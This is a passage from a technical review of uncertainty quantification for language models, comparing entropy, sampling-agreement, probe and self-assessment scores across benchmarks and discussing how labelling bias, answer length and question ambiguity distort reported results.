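Entropy does not distinguish between an ambiguous question and a model's lack of knowledge, which Baan and colleagues identify as the limitation that matters most to a user. For example, when asked which year the Eagles first won the Super Bowl, a model may answer 2017 in half its samples and 2018 in the other half. The answers may be split because the question could refer to the season or the game, or because the model lacks the facts.

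### Uncertainty and confidence

Geng and colleagues describe confidence and uncertainty as two facets of a single principle, where more of one means less of the other. Shorinwa and colleagues also treat them as mostly interchangeable, but acknowledge that others don't. Most other surveys of language models distinguish the two, though not always in the same way.

Huang et al., Liu et al. and Xia et al. follow Lin et al., who define uncertainty as the spread of possible answers and confidence as a property of a single answer. Beigi et al. define uncertainty as how little the model has learned about the input, and confidence as the probability it computes. Their example is an image classifier that has learned only cats and dogs and confidently labels a bird as one of them. Its confidence is high, and by their definition its uncertainty is high too, because it has learned nothing about birds.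 By Lin et al.'s definition its uncertainty is low, because nearly all the probability is on one label.

Authors who insist on distinguishing uncertainty from confidence don't always do so consistently. Huang and colleagues define uncertainty as a property of the whole distribution, but their formula for predictive entropy is the negative log-probability of a single answer. Liu and colleagues list semantic entropy in their table as a method that provides confidence, although its value doesn't depend on which answer the user receives. A reader can tell which of the two a method measures by checking whether its score changes when the answer changes and the question stays the same.

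### Whether chance and ignorance can be separated

Shorinwa and colleagues keep the classical split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They class doubt about tomorrow's temperature as aleatoric, and GPT-4o mini's mistake about the seventh decimal digit of √2 as epistemic. Liu and colleagues keep the terms but describe reasoning and prediction uncertainty as mixtures of the two.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the terms don't have settled meanings. They identify seven schools of thought and show that some contradict each other even in a simple case. Suppose the training data leave only two possible models, one certain that *kichwa* means "head" and the other certain that it means "tail". Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the possible models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain possible, because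 the data have ruled out all but two. A third school measures it by distance from the training data, so the uncertainty depends on how much similar text the model has seen.

Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. One school calls this error irreducible because no straight line can do better, while another calls it reducible because the person could have chosen a curve.

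Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The example they reproduce comes from image classification, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

Conversation adds another difficulty. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. More training wouldn't reveal which country the user means, so the uncertainty seems aleatoric, but a chatbot can reduce it by asking. Kirchhof and colleagues take up an argument from engineering that the labels only record which uncertainties someone intends to reduce. They recommend studying how systems can detect missing details, choose follow-up questions and explain their doubts in words. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park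 and colleagues, 2026) later called for a similar shift towards interactive systems, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) surveys that area.

These arguments count against a single split that holds for every purpose, but not against every use of the terms. As Liang and colleagues note, Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already defined the split relative to a fixed set of inputs, outputs and possible models. For a system that can't ask questions, for example, the doubt about the film's country is irreducible. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful in training, such as when choosing which data to label, if authors define them. Many researchers avoid the problem by measuring only the total uncertainty, as about 62% of the works on uncertainty estimation did in a review that Huang and colleagues cite.

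### Whether sampling is a cause or a measuring tool

Ou and colleagues count decoding as a source of uncertainty because the same token probabilities can lead to different answers. Liang and colleagues treat repeated sampling as a way to estimate a distribution that the model already has.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the one-token answers Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. If the operator switches from sampling to greedy decoding, every answer will be Canberra, and decoding uncertainty in Ou and colleagues' sense disappears. The model's distribution hasn't changed, though, and its entropy is still 0.90 nats. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 gives an entropy of 0.59 nats. On the first view, the lower temperature has reduced the system's uncertainty, while on the second it has distorted the measurement.

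Each view suits a different question. A company that wants to know whether two customers will get the same reply should count decoding as a source of uncertainty and test the system with its actual settings. The model's own distribution is a better starting point for judging whether one reply is correct, and making the output less random can hide uncertainty without resolving it.

### Tests that leave out the user

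Many developers of uncertainty scores say they want to help people decide when to trust a model. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual tests serve that aim. It reviews 40 methods with this stated purpose, found through the surveys by Shorinwa and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. It also reviews the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the methods' papers used.

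Seventeen of the benchmarks tested question answering or common sense, and 15 had a fixed set of possible answers. Real use is much more varied. In WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, only 6.3% of requests were factual questions. Devic and colleagues judged that just six benchmarks were meaningfully connected to a task someone might use a language model for. They excluded TriviaQA because mostly contestants need answers to trivia questions, and they aren't allowed to use a language model.

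Only Natural Questions and NQ-Open, which both consist of real Google searches, also had realistic inputs and were hard enough for people to want help. None of the 22 met the criterion that a bad decision could have undesirable consequences. That is a strict judgement, since two consist of medical questions.

Only one benchmark, AmbigQA, deliberately included aleatoric uncertainty. Ten of the 19 methods that learn from data had been tested on data unlike their training data. The other nine might work well only on questions like those they were trained on, a common weakness of probes.

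The third criticism is that papers report metrics such as calibration error or the Brier score but rarely check whether people make better decisions. Devic and colleagues want experiments that compare people with no advice, people with a model's advice, and people who also see the model's uncertainty. Studies of older prediction systems show that we can't assume calibration is the right goal. In one by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people did better on a real task with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. A chatbot's explanations and conversational tone could change the effect, so Devic and colleagues call for new studies with language models.

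Devic and colleagues consider the objection that simple benchmarks are a necessary first step and that human studies would slow research down. They reply that research on explaining AI decisions also began with technical measures, and only later found that explanations sometimes make people's decisions worse. This is a strong argument for testing with people any score that users will see. It applies less to a score that only decides which answers go to a human reviewer, because AUROC and risk-coverage curves measure performance on that task fairly directly. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that the usual metrics may already be useful for selective answering.

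### Which survey to consult

Ou and colleagues' table is the best place to start for someone with a particular model and a limited budget. It lists the access, training and computing each method needs, and whether the paper introducing it reports tests of ranking, calibration or coverage. Xia and colleagues give a shorter introduction to methods that work on an unmodified model without additional data. Geng and colleagues are worth reading on surrogates for closed models, a topic most later surveys barely mention.

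Liang and colleagues are more useful to developers who can read a model's internal states, because their scheme shows what a score can no longer detect when it relies on a later stage of the computation. Baan and colleagues are better on tasks with many good answers, such as translation and dialogue, and Kang and colleagues are better on answers that must stay within a supplied document. For anyone who plans to show the scores to users, Devic and colleagues are worth reading before choosing a benchmark.

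## 2025 to 2026: large comparisons and the faults found in them

A paper that introduces a new uncertainty score usually reports that it beats older ones, but each paper uses its own models, questions and labels. Larger comparisons run many methods under the same conditions. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 30 methods. Xia and colleagues tested 12 for their survey the same year, and Ou and colleagues tested 21 in 2026. The best method depended on the task, the answer length and the model. Meanwhile, other researchers found that a common way of marking answers right or wrong had distorted many published results.

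### LM-Polygraph: the best method changes with answer length

Vashurin and colleagues used eleven tasks: four sets of questions, two of translations, one of news summaries, and biographies in four languages, whose claims they checked one by one. They tested methods that need token probabilities on the base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, using the questions, translations and summaries. They tested methods that need only text on the instruction-tuned versions of those models and on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, using the questions.

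The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random) for the two base models. It pools all tasks except the biographies and shows four of the seven output-length groups.

| Score | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
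| Degree score | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

SAR combines token probabilities with similarity between samples and gives less weight to irrelevant tokens. It was not far behind the best method at any length.

Sequence probability did best on the shortest answers and fell far behind on the longest. For a one-letter answer, the sequence probability is exactly the probability of the meaning, which ten samples can only estimate roughly. For a long answer with many possible wordings, comparing meanings becomes worth the extra computation. The length groups also contain different tasks, with multiple-choice answers among the short ones and translations among the long ones, so length may not explain the whole pattern.

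P(True) was worse than random in every group. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the models were too small to judge their own answers, which fits P(True)'s much better results with the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2.

With text alone, the ranking also depended on the task. On CoQA and TriviaQA, agreement between samples clearly beat both P(True) and stated confidence. On the multiple-choice set MMLU, stated confidence did best, most consistently with GPT-4o mini.

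For single claims in biographies, CCP was the best method. It is meant to separate doubt about facts from doubt about phrasing. On English biographies by Mistral 7B it had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the probability of the claim's tokens and 0.62 for P(True). In Chinese, CCP and P(True) tied at 0.61. GPT-4 labelled the claims, and where people also labelled them, the two agreed 98% of the time in English and 89% in the other three languages. Vashurin and colleagues left sampling methods out of this test because new samples may not mention the same claims, so the result doesn't show that CCP beats the claim-by-claim version of semantic entropy.

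### With and without written reasoning

Ou and colleagues tested Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The tasks were trivia questions from TriviaQA, school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, which come with tests for the code. The four small models answered every question both directly and after writing out their reasoning. For direct answers, the degree and eigenvalue scores ranked best on average across seven metrics.

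The table shows selected results for Qwen3-4B, with AUROC first and expected calibration error second. The degree score is not in the table because its results were almost identical to those of the eigenvalue score.

| Task and setting | Sequence probability | Eigenvalue score | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, direct | 0.847 / 0.217 | 0.757 / 0.378 | 0.753 / 0.512 | 0.858 / 0.535 | 0.731 / 0.201 |
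| TriviaQA, reasoning | 0.654 / 0.441 | 0.882 / 0.131 | 0.862 / 0.082 | 0.695 / 0.448 | 0.741 / 0.290 |
| GSM8K, direct | 0.610 / 0.491 | 0.520 / 0.725 | 0.511 / 0.841 | 0.640 / 0.447 | 0.593 / 0.399 |
| GSM8K, reasoning | 0.664 / 0.824 | 0.876 / 0.051 | 0.735 / 0.288 | 0.715 / 0.377 | 0.727 / 0.066 |
| HumanEval, direct | 0.475 / 0.289 | 0.483 / 0.348 | 0.471 / 0.391 | 0.636 / 0.404 | 0.658 / 0.183 |
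| HumanEval, reasoning | 0.424 / 0.662 | 0.449 / 0.470 | 0.411 / 0.525 | 0.547 / 0.597 | 0.544 / 0.197 |

On TriviaQA, sequence probability and P(True) beat the eigenvalue score by about 0.1 when the model answered directly, but trailed it by about 0.2 when the model wrote out its reasoning first. This reversal doesn't hold for every model. With Llama 3.2 3B, the eigenvalue score was already far ahead on direct answers, at 0.836 against 0.597 for sequence probability.

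On programming, the two scores that did best overall were no better than chance with Qwen3-4B and reached an AUROC of about 0.6 with the Llama models' direct answers. Correct programs can look very different from one another, and an entailment model trained on ordinary sentences may not reliably detect when two programs do the same thing. With only 164 problems, the margins of error on these AUROCs are mostly 0.04 to 0.05.

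Across the small models and methods, reasoning improved the ranking metrics by an average of 4.5% on TriviaQA and 33% on GSM8K, but worsened them by 2% on HumanEval. Methods that compare samples gained 16%, while methods that need one answer gained 10%. Ou and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives sampling methods more to compare.

Part of the gain on GSM8K comes from higher accuracy. Qwen3-4B's results imply that it got roughly 4% of the problems right when answering directly and about 83% when reasoning. Two of the three ranking metrics, the areas under the precision-recall and accuracy-rejection curves, rise with accuracy even if the uncertainty score is random. AUROC doesn't, so the rise in the eigenvalue score's AUROC from 0.520 to 0.876 is better evidence that reasoning helped the score separate right answers from wrong ones.

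Two of the figures for direct answers on GSM8K look unreliable. If 4% of the answers are right, even a perfect ranking gives an area under the accuracy-rejection curve of about 17 out of 100. The reported areas are 31 for stated confidence and 38 for P(True), so the researchers probably scored these two methods on a different, more accurate set of answers.

The overall ranking also leaves out DeepSeek-V3, on which Ou and colleagues tried seven methods with direct answers. The eigenvalue score's AUROC on that model was 0.573 on TriviaQA, 0.685 on GSM8K and 0.414 on HumanEval. BSDetector, which combines agreement between samples with the model's own assessment, reached 0.810 on GSM8K. The evidence that the degree and eigenvalue scores are the best general choice therefore comes only from models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. The paper also reports an "empirical scaling law" that larger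 models are less uncertain, but it compared only two sizes in each of two model families, which is weak evidence for a law.

### Why a good ranking can come with bad calibration

With reasoning, sequence probability ranked Qwen3-4B's GSM8K answers better than chance (0.664) but had a calibration error of 0.824. The likely cause is the length of the solutions, which pushes nearly every sequence probability close to zero, though the probabilities can still rank the answers usefully. Because about 83% of the solutions are right, near-zero probabilities produce a calibration error close to the accuracy.

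Similarly, on direct TriviaQA answers, P(True) has the best ranking and the worst calibration in its row of the table. Entropy and eigenvalue scores aren't probabilities, so their calibration error also depends on how the researchers convert them to numbers between 0 and 1.

Vashurin and colleagues compared four ways of converting a raw uncertainty score into a confidence. Linear and quantile scaling use only the scores, while the other two use labelled answers to match confidence to answer quality. Binning groups the labelled answers by uncertainty and uses each group's average quality as the confidence, which can change the ranking of answers if a more uncertain group has a higher average. Isotonic regression fits a curve in which confidence never rises as uncertainty rises. For example, if labelled answers with an entropy near 0.2 were right 90% of the time and those with an entropy near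 1.5 were right half the time, the curve would convert 0.2 to a confidence of 0.9 and 1.5 to 0.5. Entropies in between would get confidences between 0.5 and 0.9.

The two methods that use labels gave much better calibrated confidences for almost every score, and isotonic regression left the prediction rejection ratio about the same. Anyone with a few hundred labelled answers can therefore choose a score mainly for its ranking and calibrate it afterwards. Vashurin and colleagues fitted the conversion on training questions from the same datasets as the test, so their result doesn't show that the conversion works on other kinds of question.

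### How a biased label favours a biased score

All of these figures depend on the correctness labels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) works out how labelling errors affect the AUROC.

Random errors are fairly harmless. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, Santilli and colleagues' formula simplifies to

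$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a+b-1)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When *a* and *b* are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and a true AUROC of 0.70 as 0.66. Every method's score moves towards 0.5, but the ranking of the methods stays the same, apart from chance variation in small samples.

The order of the methods can change when the correctness label and the uncertainty score share a bias. Answer length is the clearest example. ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap label, finds the longest series of words that an answer shares with the reference, in the same order. Its F1 version balances the share of the reference that the answer covers against the share of the answer that matches. If the reference is the single word "Canberra", an answer of *L* words that includes it scores 2/(*L* + 1). The answer "Canberra" therefore scores 1,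 while the six-word answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong at a threshold of 0.3.

Take eight answers to questions with one-word references.

| Answers | Truth | Overlap label |
|---|---|---|
| Two short, correct | right | right |
| Two long, correct | right | wrong |
| Two short, incorrect | wrong | wrong |
| Two long, incorrect | wrong | wrong |

If length itself is the uncertainty score, with longer answers counted as more doubtful, its AUROC against the truth is 0.5, no better than chance, because right and wrong answers are equally long. The overlap labels mark two answers right and six wrong, which gives twelve pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The answer labelled wrong is longer in eight pairs, and the lengths are equal in the other four. Each tie counts as half, so the measured AUROC is (8 + 2)/12, or 0.83.

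A perfect score, which gives the four correct answers one low value and the four incorrect ones a high value, also gets 0.83. It correctly ranks the eight pairs where the answer labelled wrong is actually wrong, and ties on the four where that answer is long but correct. A very good score, with a true AUROC of 0.9 and no connection to length, would get 0.77, so it would look worse than counting words.

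Uncertainty scores depend on answer length to varying degrees. Sequence probability falls with every extra token, so labels that penalise long answers raise its measured performance. The same labels would lower the measured performance of a score that tends to treat long answers as more certain.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven kinds of label, using four datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. Changing only the label changed how the methods ranked. Answer length alone was competitive as an uncertainty measure when the labels measured overlap in words or similarity between numerical representations of the texts, but it came last when the labels came from judge models.

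The researchers also collected four human judgements for each of 450 answers. The judges that agreed best with people were a prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to check whether one text is consistent with another. The overlap labels were very sensitive to the threshold. Published studies had used thresholds from 0.1 to 1, and a badly chosen one gave almost every answer the same label. ROUGE-L recall avoids the length problem by ignoring extra text in the answer, but a model can exploit it by listing several answers alongside the right one.

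Any other feature that affects both the label and the score can cause the same problem. Rare words may raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the overlap with the reference. A judge model may rate a certain writing style more highly, which could matter for methods that ask a model to state its confidence. Using one model both to compute the score and to judge the answers is especially risky, since its mistakes in the two tasks are likely to coincide.

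### Better labels, lower scores

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) measured how much the reported performance depends on labelling answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three question sets and labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

Three people also marked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o mini's. The researchers deliberately included answers on which the two labels conflicted, so both methods would probably match human marking more often on an ordinary sample.

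The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three question sets. The first two result columns compare ROUGE-L labels with judge labels when the prompt contains no example answers. The last two use judge labels and five example answers in the prompt.

| Score | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
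| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of ten samples | – | – | 0.721 | 0.713 |

EigenScore, which measures the spread of hidden states across samples, performed better than semantic entropy under ROUGE-L but worse under the judge. Its correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. These results cast doubt on the large gains on CoQA and SQuAD reported for EigenScore by Chen and colleagues, who also used word-overlap thresholds to define a correct answer.

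The abstract's figure of 45.9% for the largest drop is somewhat too high. Perplexity's AUROC for Mistral on real Google queries fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31%. The abstract's percentage comes from dividing the difference by the lower number instead of the starting one. Better labels also don't lower every result. For Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better with the judge's labels than with ROUGE-L's.

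Janiak and colleagues also made Mistral's answers longer, without changing any facts, by repeating the sentences in them. After four rounds of copying, the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L on the Google queries had risen from 0.852 to 0.964.

Average length did surprisingly well even under judge labels, beating EigenScore and perplexity on Mistral, though it didn't beat semantic entropy on either model. Santilli and colleagues found that length comes last under good labels, but they asked for one brief, complete sentence and measured the length of a single answer. Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers, which the models often failed to give, and the wrong answers tended to be longer. Whether length really signals error or only appears to because of the labels therefore depends on the setting, which makes it a useful baseline for any new method.

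### When the wording gives away the label

A dataset can also make errors too easy to find. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on 12 open models and six collections of text. They found that a baseline that measures only text similarity, with no access to the model's internal states, was close to perfect on widely used benchmarks. If the wording alone identifies the false answers, a high score doesn't show that a method has measured a model's uncertainty.

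Under controlled conditions, most established methods performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA, by Azaria and Mitchell, and DRIFT, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduce in the paper that reports these results. Both are classifiers trained on hidden states from the upper layers, so they may do worse on unfamiliar subjects.

### Which results hold up, and what a fair test needs

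In LM-Polygraph, token probabilities work best for very short answers and sampling works best for long ones. This pattern doesn't depend on overlap labels, because Vashurin and colleagues marked MMLU and GSM8K answers as right or wrong and used AlignScore for the comparison by length. Their results on summaries show that overlap labels can change how good a method looks. Conditional PMI, which compares an output's probability with and without the source text, was far better than every other method on news summaries when judged by ROUGE-L. It was worse than random for all but the shortest outputs when the results were pooled by length and judged by AlignScore. Semantic entropy's advantage over perplexity and EigenScore also holds on Mistral, but perplexity was slightly ahead on Llama with five examples.

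The evidence that self-assessment performs poorly is weaker, because it comes mostly from models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of 2026, whose stated confidence can be much better calibrated than that of earlier models.

Santilli and colleagues advise checking any judge's labels against human labels before using the judge on a new task. A fair test should also report AUROC for each task and calibration before and after rescaling.

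The methods should also get the same number of samples. On Mistral, semantic entropy's lead over answer length fell by about half, from 0.039 to 0.019, when length was averaged over the same ten samples instead of taken from a single answer. Finally, the test should include questions from sources that were not used to train a probe, fit a confidence scale or choose a threshold.

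## 2025 to 2026: ambiguous questions and errors the model repeats

Semantic entropy can be high when a model knows the answer and low when its answer is wrong. A model asked to name one part of the fire triangle may say heat in one sample, fuel in the next and oxygen in a third. All three are right, but semantic entropy is as high as if the model were guessing. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, asked a Mistral chat model who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. It named J.K. Rowling, who wrote the book but didn't publish it, with a probability of 0.99 and a semantic entropy of almost zero.

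### Why entropy works when only one answer is right

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, first released in November 2025, argue that entropy and similar scores do well in most tests because the questions have a single right answer. They compare the model's distribution over meanings, *p*, with a true distribution, *p\**, which gives each valid answer its proper share. Total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

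$$\underbrace{\text{CE}(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

CE is the cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. If only one answer is valid, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is −log of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

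In that case, high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because a model that spreads its probability widely gives little to any one answer, including the right one. With two possible answers, an entropy of at least 0.61 nats means that neither has a probability above 0.7, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats.

Low entropy offers a weaker guarantee. An entropy of at most 0.325 nats means that one answer has a probability of at least 0.9, but that answer could be wrong. Good average performance limits how often such confident errors occur. Suppose the epistemic uncertainty averages 0.5 nats over all questions, and 80% of them have an entropy this low. Each confident error contributes at least −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats, so confident errors can make up at most 0.5/(0.8 × 2.3), or 27%, of the low-entropy questions. This limit still allows many confident errors, even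 when each question has only one right answer.

Both guarantees fail when a question has several valid answers. Suppose a model gives three answers a probability of 1/3 each, so the entropy is 1.10 nats. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero if all three are equally valid, but 1.10 nats if only one is right. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so epistemic uncertainty can't be calculated from them alone. Tomov and colleagues prove that this problem arises for every distribution a model might produce.

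Ensembles have the same problem. If three models are each certain of a different part of the fire triangle, their mutual information is at its maximum even though their average prediction is exactly right.

### Scores on questions with several answers

Testing this requires an estimate of *p\**. Tomov and colleagues took 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, two sets of questions with multiple answers, and counted how often English Wikipedia mentions the fact behind each answer. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives shares of 0.67 and 0.33. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar shares.

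They tested seven scores on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for the base version of Gemma 3 12B. Each figure is the probability that a score correctly ranks two questions by epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is chance level, as with AUROC. An asterisk marks the sets with estimated answer shares.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
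|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| SAR | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Semantic entropy was the best score on TriviaQA but did little better than chance on MAQA*. AmbigQA* was easier, mainly because many of its questions have one dominant answer. On the most ambiguous questions, several scores did worse than chance.

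The problem was worse in larger models. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model's answers vary mostly when it lacks the knowledge to answer, while a large model's answers vary more often because several of them are valid.

The target measures how closely a model's answers match Wikipedia's proportions, not whether they are correct. A model that says "Elsa" every time is always right, but the researchers assign a probability of 0.01 to any valid answer missing from the samples, so this model gets an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.9 nats. A model would get the same value on a question with one answer if it gave the right answer a probability of only 0.41. The experiment shows that the scores can't measure how well a model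 knows the full range of answers, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can find wrong ones.

### Ambiguity and right-or-wrong labels

The original MAQA study (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2025) reported better results for entropy. According to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), the study found that having several valid answers badly weakened stated confidence and scores based on the top token, but entropy and agreement between samples stayed useful. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues asked models to list all the valid answers at once, and a model that knows the fire triangle can give the same full list every time.

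Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, rewrote MAQA questions into 539 sets of three versions. One version has a single answer, and another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third leaves out a necessary detail, as in "When was that building constructed?" They tested about twenty scores on three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

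For questions with one answer, methods that combine token probabilities with agreement between samples, such as CoCoA, had the best prediction rejection ratios. When several answers were acceptable, disagreement between samples no longer suggested an error, so token-probability methods such as mean token entropy could do better. Stated confidence was among the best methods for questions with missing details, especially with the larger models. In that test, the judge accepted a reply only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. The models nearly always answered anyway, so a score could do well just by recognising questions with missing details.

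Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to correct for ambiguity directly. They trained a classifier to estimate the chance that a question is ambiguous, then trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions and weighted the two predictors by that chance. For comparison, they chose between the predictors using the datasets' own ambiguity labels. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3-14B.

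| Dataset and score | Without ambiguity | With dataset labels | With predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, six scores together | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, six scores together | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Predicted ambiguity helped semantic entropy more than the labels did, although the classifier's AUROC was only 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's graded probabilities, which carry more information than a yes-or-no label. The classifier probably also picks up signs of error unrelated to ambiguity. On TriviaQA, the ratio for iterative prompting rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with predicted ambiguity, but fell to 0.196 with the labels. The gains from the labels are modest, but they are a more reliable measure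 of how much knowing about ambiguity helps. For the six scores together, these gains nearly disappear on TriviaQA.

### The same wrong answer every time

Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only errors that change from sample to sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined errors that repeat. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer.

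They then compared these errors with an equal number of ordinary errors that varied between samples. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.846 | 0.624 |
| P(True) | 0.802 | 0.684 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.923 | 0.522 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.899 | 0.740 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.927 | 0.792 |

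Semantic entropy went from having nearly the best score to being nearly useless, and its score fell below 0.5 for most of the other combinations of model and dataset. This is largely because of how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. Repeated errors have an entropy of about zero by definition, while some correct answers vary, so the errors look more certain. The drops for P(True) and the probes are more informative because they don't follow from the definition.

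How much this matters depends on how common repeated errors are. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up more of the total in larger models, so checking whether samples agree would catch a smaller share of errors.

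Simhi and colleagues looked for confident errors on questions that the model could answer, whereas some confident errors come from gaps or false claims in the training data. They kept questions that a model got right in all six attempts, then asked them again after a short introduction. In one introduction, a child wanted help with a school project. If the answer was now wrong, they checked whether the model's certainty exceeded the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. It did for between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty.

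These are percentages of a small group. For the Mistral chat model on TriviaQA, the child's introduction led to 1,338 errors and 16,512 right answers. Some answers counted as errors may also be correct. In one of six examples that Simhi and colleagues print, a model answers "Molly Parker" to "who played the mom on lost in space?" The reference answer is June Lockhart, who played the part in the 1960s series, but Parker played it in the 2018 remake. In another, the model correctly gives "species richness" as the measure of how many species live in an area. Ambiguous questions can thus inflate the count of confident errors, although the error about the publisher of *Harry Potter* is real.

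### Are these scores just clustering?

In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that confident errors expose a basic mistake in the field. In their view, most uncertainty scores for language models measure the consistency of answers rather than their truth. They compare these scores to clustering algorithms, which sort data without knowing the correct groups and so can measure how tight the groups are, but not whether they correspond to anything real.

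The description is accurate for semantic entropy and the graph-based scores. Swapping Canberra and Sydney in the ten answers about Australia's capital would leave the entropy at 0.90 nats, so the score can't depend on which city is the capital. It is still useful when wrong answers tend to vary, as the 0.923 in Tan and colleagues' test shows. But according to the paper, easy errors dominate such averages, while the most dangerous ones go undetected.

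The case against P(True) is weaker. Chen, Da and colleagues plot a model's hidden states while it judges its own answers, and show that states with a high P(True) lie apart from states with a low one. They conclude that P(True) measures how close an answer is to the centre of the model's own beliefs. But P(True) is computed from those hidden states, so we should expect some separation whether or not the judgement tracks the truth. In Tan and colleagues' tests on repeated errors, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.75, so it contains some information that agreement between samples lacks, though not always much.

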